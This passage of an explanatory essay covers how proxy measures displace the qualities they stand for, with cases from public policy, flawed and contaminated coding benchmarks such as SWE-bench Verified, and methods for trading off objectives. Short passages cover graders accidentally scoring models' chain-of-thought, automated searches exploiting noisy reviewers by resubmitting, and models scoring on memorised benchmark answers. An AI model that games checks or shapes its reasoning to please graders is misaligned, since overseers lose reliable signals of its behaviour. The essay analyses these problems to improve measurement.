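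That dependence on local knowledge also makes the hide easy to abuse. Suppose an official gives his cousin twice as much land as anyone else and says that the soil is poor. A stranger would struggle to prove him wrong. If the king had promised ten acres, anyone with a measuring chain could expose the favouritism. Porter's history therefore explains both what institutions lose when they turn judgements into numbers and why outsiders can use those numbers to check on people in power. Outsiders did so when they compared the hospital software's scores with patients' illnesses, and when reporters calculated Amsterdam's error rates.

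Even prominent critics of metrics don't want to abolish them. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* quotes the historian Jerry Muller, who blames "metric fixation" rather than measurement itself. Someone can publish a number without making it a goal. For example, a council could publish how long each applicant waits for housing, so that residents can spot favouritism, while its staff still ask which families most need a home.

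To make officials answerable for a number, the public has to attach consequences to it, and the experiments with pay suggest that consequences encourage people to treat the measure as the quality. Nguyen proposes using standard targets where large-scale cooperation is worth the loss of detail, such as for vaccination or carbon emissions, and leaving matters like fitness or family life to individuals and small groups.

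Nguyen also doubts that choosing a target together avoids the problem. In a slightly fictionalised example from his own university, humanities staff agreed to push for 5% more posts and a 20% increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked to hire people who did creative work, but no one could track creativity over the years, so the staff had to leave it out of their targets, even though they may all have valued it.

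### SWE-bench Verified and its successor

AI companies have faced a similar difficulty with SWE-bench Verified, the set of programming problems from which the maintainers' review took its tasks. Researchers released the original SWE-bench in 2023, taking each problem from an issue reported and resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the issue's description and the code from before the fix, and its solution has to pass tests that it can't see. Some tests rejected correct solutions, so OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it released the 500 that remained.

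According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), SWE-bench Verified was initially a strong signal of progress, and AI companies routinely reported their scores on it when they launched models. The score was the share of 500 old Python problems that a model solved, but it was easy to read as a measure of the model's skill at software engineering.

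Over six months, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems, so it audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that rejected correct solutions. In one problem, the tests required a function called "get_annotation", which the description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name would fail.

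The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems, which OpenAI picked because they were difficult. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. If all the others were sound, a model that solved all of them and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. The best models were already close to that, so they would soon have had to pass unfair tests to score higher.

Some models had an advantage on those tests. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original solution or details of the description for some problems, which indicates that the models had seen those problems in training. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. A higher score could therefore reflect more exposure to the answers. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the scores and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench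 Pro.

SWE-Bench Pro had already begun to serve as a public indicator. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) shows the benchmark's results on its dashboard of AI progress (CAIS, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*). The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI stopped recommending it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249.

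Some of the flaws made tasks unfairly hard, while others let incomplete solutions pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved only the sound ones would score at most 70% overall, so at least 10 points of the 80.3% must have come from broken tasks.

OpenAI sells models that these benchmarks rank, so it has an interest in which benchmarks people use. But it published examples that others can check, and the research organisation Epoch AI also labels the older benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

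OpenAI's staff questioned in their audits whether the scores still reflected programming skill, so the audits don't show that they had confused the two. However, they published the first audit 18 months after releasing the benchmark, and they say slow progress led them to ask. The unfair tests had been there the whole time. Even with perfect tests, the score would have left out much of what the maintainers looked for in their review.

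### Signs of the substitution

An organisation can check for the same mistake by asking staff what its main measure leaves out. If they can't name anything, they may have forgotten that it is a proxy, much as governments overlooked the warnings published with the Human Development Index. They should also be able to say what evidence would make them change or drop the measure. Nguyen's walker can keep her step target without being captured because she can find out if it isn't working.

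Another sign is that people question the measure only when the results disappoint. A sudden rise deserves the same scrutiny as a plateau, because a flawed test can produce either, as the two coding benchmarks did. Staff may also start to discount evidence that isn't numerical, as OpenAI did when it launched the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease.

An organisation can also check whether a measure has replaced the quality by looking at what it has stopped doing. Some law schools, for example, gave up serving their communities, which the rankings didn't count. If a software team no longer writes documentation or repairs old code, and nobody remembers deciding that this work was unimportant, the team may have stopped because its metrics don't count it.

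Government Executive mentions outside data collection and vigorous auditing as common defences against gaming. These can catch a hospital that falsifies its waiting times, but not managers who report an accurate figure and mistake it for good care. To catch that mistake, auditors would have to examine patients as well as records, and check whether those who waited the shortest time were also the ones who got the treatment they needed.

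## Alternatives to maximising one score

A team that knows its main measure leaves out a quality it cares about can start by measuring that quality too. Each program then has two scores, and the team needs a way to choose which program to release when one is faster and another is easier to read.

### Weighted sums

The most common method multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Suppose three versions of a payroll program have these scores out of 10:

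| Version | Speed | Readability |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 4 |
| Readable | 0 | 10 |

Suppose three versions of a program score 10, 4 and 0 for speed and 0, 4 and 10 for readability. If speed has a weight of *w* and readability has a weight of 1 − *w*, their totals are 10*w*, 4 and 10 − 10*w*. The first and last totals add up to 10, so at least one of them is always 5 or more, and the balanced version never wins. Changing the weights can only switch the choice from one extreme to the other, even if a manager wants some of each quality.

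Weighted sums miss the balanced version here because it falls short of 5 and 5, the midpoint between the extremes. If it scored 6 on both, it would win whenever *w* was between 0.4 and 0.6. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) describes weighted sums as problematic when nobody knows in advance how the possible compromises compare with the extremes. In *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization*, Frommann (2026) tried 99 weights on a continuous range of designs whose compromises fell slightly short in this way, and the weighted sum selected only the extremes.

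Other formulas can select the balanced version. One multiplies each version's shortfalls from a perfect 10 by the weights and picks the version whose largest result is smallest. With equal weights, the balanced version wins because its largest shortfall is 6, compared with 10 for the others. It wins for any speed weight between 0.375 and 0.625. But the manager has to justify the formula as well as the weights.

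Rejecting the compromise, as a weighted sum does, is sometimes the right choice. A company with hundreds of similar jobs could use the fast version for half of them and the readable version for the rest. It would average 5 for speed and 5 for readability, better than the balanced version on both, though this would be little help to a maintainer who inherits one of the unreadable programs. Mannion and colleagues distinguish decisions where the average over many cases matters, such as a government's series of funding decisions, from those where each individual outcome matters, such as a patient's treatment.

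It is less clear how often weighted sums miss good trade-offs when training neural networks. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) points out that no method can beat well-chosen weights when the problem is convex, meaning that a blend of two models never has a larger error than the average of their errors. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that weighted sums can miss some of the best trade-offs even in very simple networks, but it also calls for a new theory to explain why weighted sums work so well in practice.

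Improving a total score can also make one of its parts worse. Kloumann and Tygert cite a 1961 result by Willard James and Charles Stein about estimating three or more unrelated quantities, such as a bridge's length, a patient's temperature and a program's running time, from equally noisy measurements. An analyst can expect a lower total squared error if she uses all the measurements for each estimate. But the expected error for one quantity can rise, so a doctor who needs only the temperature has no reason to include the bridge's length.

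### Keeping the Pareto front

The team can put off choosing weights by keeping every version on the Pareto front. A version is on the front if no other version beats it on one criterion without doing worse on another. All three versions of the payroll program qualify. A version that scored 3 on both criteria would not qualify, because the balanced version scores higher on both.

Developers can discard a version that is worse than another on one measure and no better on the rest without deciding how much readability is worth. Champion suggests that discarding it may also be a duty to the people a model judges. If another model would be just as fair and more accurate, those people have a reason to object to the one in use.

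Someone still has to choose a design from the Pareto front. Frommann notes that this choice always requires a scalar formula or an equivalent description of preferences. Kloumann and Tygert write that in economics, fairness is the question of which point on the front to choose. A division of money that gives one person everything is on the front, because nobody else can gain unless that person loses.

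Champion distinguishes setting priorities before the search from setting them afterwards. If a hospital already knows what trade-off it wants, it can search directly for one model that meets it, which usually takes less computation. If it doesn't, seeing the available trade-offs may help. Suppose three models score 10, 9 and 5 on accuracy and 2, 7 and 8 on simplicity. Engineers call the second model a knee, because switching to the first gains one point of accuracy but loses five of simplicity, and switching to the third gains one point of simplicity but loses four of accuracy. Many people would choose the knee without agreeing on how to weight accuracy against simplicity. However, when priorities are set after the search, a manager can choose them to favour a particular model.

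Champion describes a comparison by Suyun Liu and Luis Nunes Vicente of two ways to search for good trade-offs, one guided by limits and one without built-in priorities. They trained models to predict income accurately with little disparity by sex or race. Each search found better models than the other in some parts of the front, so neither is clearly better. The search without priorities covered the front more evenly and could update it as new data arrived.

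The Pareto front becomes less useful as the number of criteria grows. If 1,000 programs had random, unrelated scores, about 7 would be on the front with two criteria, 157 with five and 765 with ten. Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization*, part of its AlphaEvolve guide, therefore recommends no more than three to five metrics. With too many, almost every program is ahead on some metric, and the search spends most of its time improving trivial or noisy ones.

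### Limits and the prices they imply

The same guide gives two simpler methods, using the example of a shop that wants goods in stock without holding too much inventory. One is a weighted formula in which the score rises with the in-stock rate and falls with each unit of inventory. The other maximises the in-stock rate alone, but gives a large negative score to any plan that exceeds an inventory budget.

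A limit may seem to avoid putting a price on inventory. Suppose the shop's options are:

| Inventory (units) | In-stock rate |
|---|---|
| 80 | 90% |
| 90 | 93% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 110 | 96% |
| 120 | 96.5% |

With a budget of 100 units, the shop reaches 95%. The last ten units added 2 percentage points, and ten more would add 1. By stopping there, the shop acts as if holding ten fewer units is worth between 1 and 2 points. Maximising a weighted score that subtracts 1.5 points for every ten units leads to the same choice, since 100 units score 95 − 15 = 80, while 90 and 110 both score 79.5.

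The budget implies this price because it is binding, meaning the shop would hold more stock without it. If stock beyond 120 units never helped, a budget of 200 units would imply a price of zero.

Limits and weights give different results when circumstances change. In December, the next ten units might add 5 points. The budget still holds the shop to 100 units, so the implied penalty for those ten units rises to at least 5 points. Under the weighted formula, the penalty stays at 1.5 points and the shop orders more stock. A limit therefore suits a designer who is surer of the acceptable amount than of the right penalty, as with a patient's exposure to radiation.

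A limit can also select options that no weighted sum of the scores would. If the payroll team requires a readability score of at least 3 and then maximises speed, it gets the balanced version. No gain in speed can make up for a score below 3. Readability above 3 isn't rewarded, so the team should expect programs close to the minimum. If the readability score is a flawed proxy, some programs will reach 3 because of its flaws rather than because they are readable enough.

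Champion notes that if the limit is too tight, no solution exists, and if it is loose, many solutions may satisfy it. The penalty for breaking the limit must exceed anything the search could gain by doing so. For example, a penalty of 3 points doesn't stop a plan that gains 5 points by exceeding the budget. Google Cloud suggests repeating the search at several limits to trace the Pareto front, but then someone again has to choose a solution from it.

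### Strict priorities and "good enough"

Another option is to rank the objectives in strict priority order, like the hospital's rule that savings only break ties between equally safe options. Freitas (2024), in *The Case for Hybrid Multi-Objective Optimisation in High-Stakes Machine Learning Applications*, argues that people find a priority order much easier to justify than weights. Most users can say that accuracy matters more than keeping the model small, but few could defend weights of 0.8 and 0.2 over 0.67 and 0.33.

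The drawback is that the lower-ranked aim may never count. If accuracy ranks first and is measured to many decimal places, two models almost never tie exactly, so the rule ignores fairness in practice. Freitas's solution is to treat two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a set tolerance, typically 1–5% of the range. With a tolerance of 0.01, a model with accuracy 0.69 and fairness 0.85 beats one with accuracy 0.70 and fairness 0.80. But a model with accuracy 0.90 beats both, whatever its fairness score.

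Tolerances can also make the ranking circular. For example, a model with accuracy 0.68 and fairness 0.90 would tie with the 0.69 model on accuracy and beat it on fairness, just as the 0.69 model beats the 0.70 one. But the 0.70 model would beat the 0.68 one, because their accuracies differ by more than 0.01. If a search compares models in pairs, the winner may therefore depend on the order of the comparisons. The team can avoid this by keeping only the models within 0.01 of the most accurate one and picking the fairest of those.

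Freitas proposes combining priority orders with the Pareto front. A hospital choosing a model for a cancer test might rank missed cancers above false alarms in an accuracy group, and violations of medical knowledge above model size in an interpretability group. One model then replaces another if it is better in at least one group and worse in neither. This leaves fewer models to choose from than a front with four separate criteria, and the hospital never has to rank accuracy against interpretability. Freitas illustrates the method with small numerical examples but doesn't test it on a real decision.

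Satisficing, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting the first option that meets a set standard, can limit the damage from a poor proxy. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed errors, the highest-scoring of 1,000 programs was less than a tenth of a standard deviation better than average. If the developer instead tests programs one at a time and takes the first to reach a score that one in ten would reach, her choice is about 0.7 standard deviations better than average. This is because enormous errors are rare, and most programs that reach a modest score do so partly on merit.

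When the proxy is sound, this protection leads to a worse choice. With normally distributed errors, the same rule yields a program about 1.2 standard deviations above average, whereas taking the highest score yields 2.3. A developer who doesn't know which kind of error she faces may therefore be giving up quality to guard against a problem she doesn't have. She also can't tell from the scores how high to set the threshold.

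### Objectives that change with the context

The right priorities may also depend on the situation. An assistant that summarises a user's own notes needs to be clear and accurate. If the notes contain someone else's medical records, privacy matters too. In *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, Zhou, Chen and He (2026) propose that an AI system should first identify which objectives and limits apply and whose interests are at stake. It should then discard any action that breaks one of those limits and choose the most useful of the rest. The possible actions include asking a question, refusing, and referring the matter to a person.

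A short proof shows why fixed weights can fail. Suppose two replies each keep the same scores for helpfulness and risk across two situations, but a privacy rule makes one reply right in the first situation and the other right in the second. A formula that uses only those scores must rank the replies the same way both times, whatever its weights, so it gets one situation wrong.

The proof is correct but modest, since no rule can respond to information it doesn't receive. Zhou and colleagues accept that a single score could get both situations right if it also took the privacy rule into account. Under their proposed test, one score is enough if its ranking agrees closely with human judgement, the actions it selects rarely break active limits, and neither result gets much worse under unusual or hostile conditions.

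Zhou and colleagues' position paper reports no experiments. They suggest testing systems on pairs of similar requests that call for different behaviour, and counting both needless refusals and broken limits. Their proposal shifts much of the difficulty to classifying the situation. If the classifier labels a medical question as casual conversation, the system will not apply the relevant limits. They acknowledge that the classifier could itself become an unreliable proxy, and they leave open who has the authority to decide which objectives apply.

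### Measures kept out of training

All these methods still use every available measure to choose a solution. A developer can instead keep one measure out of the search and use it only to check the chosen solution.

A measure that wasn't used for selection stays informative longer because no program has been chosen for its errors on that measure. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the best-scoring of 1,000 programs had an average true quality of 2.3 but scored about twice that. If the developer tests the winner again with a measure whose errors are independent, the new score will average the true 2.3. The check is weaker when both measures share a flaw. If two groups of raters both prefer long answers, the second group won't expose a model that learned to please the first by writing too much.

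AlphaEvolve's guide reports that when the search received separate scores for five benchmarks, it could overfit to some of them, finding programs that suited those tests and little else. Programs found using only the total score did better on benchmarks that the search hadn't used, so the single score was the better objective in this case.

AI companies have a similar reason to leave a model's written reasoning out of its training score, since rewarding how the reasoning looks can make it less informative. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) states that the company hides this reasoning from automated graders. Developers can easily expose the reasoning to graders by mistake. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses training runs for recent OpenAI models in which graders had scored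 the reasoning. Its reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

Repeatedly using a held-out measure to select models makes it less reliable, even if it is never used in training. Suppose a team produces 100 equally good models, checks each once and releases the one with the best result. If the check has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the winner will appear about 2.5 standard deviations better than the average model, although it is no better. The same happens more slowly when a team checks a model, changes it and checks again until it passes.

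A held-out measure is useful only if someone acts on bad results, but each time the team does so, the measure influences which model they release. The team can delay the build-up of this influence by checking only a few finalists or replacing the measure regularly. Keeping the measure out of training also prevents the model from learning from it.

### Human judgement with the power to block

Some qualities have no measure good enough to reserve as a separate check. A team can still have a person examine the final candidates and reject any of them without giving a number, as OpenAI promised to do after the GPT-4o update.

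Kloumann and Tygert argue that setting boundaries may be more robust than searching for the best permitted option when people disagree, face uncertainty or try to cheat. They use law as their model. Legislators can't foresee every situation or write rules that never conflict, so they mostly prohibit certain acts and leave judges to resolve the difficult cases. Similarly, Kloumann and Tygert want whoever runs an algorithm to forbid known harms and correct new ones as fast as possible.

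They also compare this with medicine. A doctor orders many tests and tries to bring each result into a normal range, which may differ from patient to patient. She may tolerate high blood fats while she brings down a patient's blood pressure, then change her priorities if the risk of stroke rises. No single health score could cover every such case in advance.

Prohibitions don't determine which permitted option to choose, so they work best alongside another method. Quick correction also requires someone to notice the harm while it is still reversible. A crashed payroll program meets that condition, but code that slowly becomes unmaintainable may not. Kloumann and Tygert warn that boundaries may fail if too many people push against them.

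Human judgement is also noisy. The maintainers who reviewed old human-written changes approved only about two-thirds of them, although the projects had accepted them all. Adding reviewers doesn't remove the noise. Suppose each reviewer blocks 10% of sound programs and catches 60% of flawed ones. Three independent reviewers who can each block a release would catch 94% of the flawed programs but also block 27% of the sound ones.

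An automated search can also exploit the noise. A flawed program has a 40% chance of getting past any one of these reviewers. If the search can resubmit it to a new reviewer after each rejection, the chance of approval within five attempts rises to 92%. Their approval then becomes another proxy, so a team that relies on it has to limit resubmissions.

Human review is also slow. At half an hour per program, reviewing 1,000 candidates would take 500 hours, so a reviewer can realistically examine only a few finalists. Rejecting a fast finalist that nobody could maintain won't recover a readable program that the search has already discarded.

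Bias is harder to correct because a reviewer may not know she has it. The main reply to Kloumann and Tygert is therefore that outsiders can audit a number more easily than discretion. They can run the same formula on the same data to see whether they get the same result, or change one input, such as an applicant's nationality, to see whether the score changes. They can't test a caseworker's decision this way because she would remember the original case.

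The reply is strong, but outsiders can audit a formula only if they have access to it and its data, which most don't. They can also audit discretionary decisions in bulk, as Amsterdam did when it found bias in its caseworkers' past decisions. Such an audit can show that caseworkers treat one group worse on average, but not whether that bias affected a particular applicant. Written reasons and a right of appeal help that applicant more, since they let a second person judge the same facts. Both take time, and the reasons may be as misleading as any other explanation.
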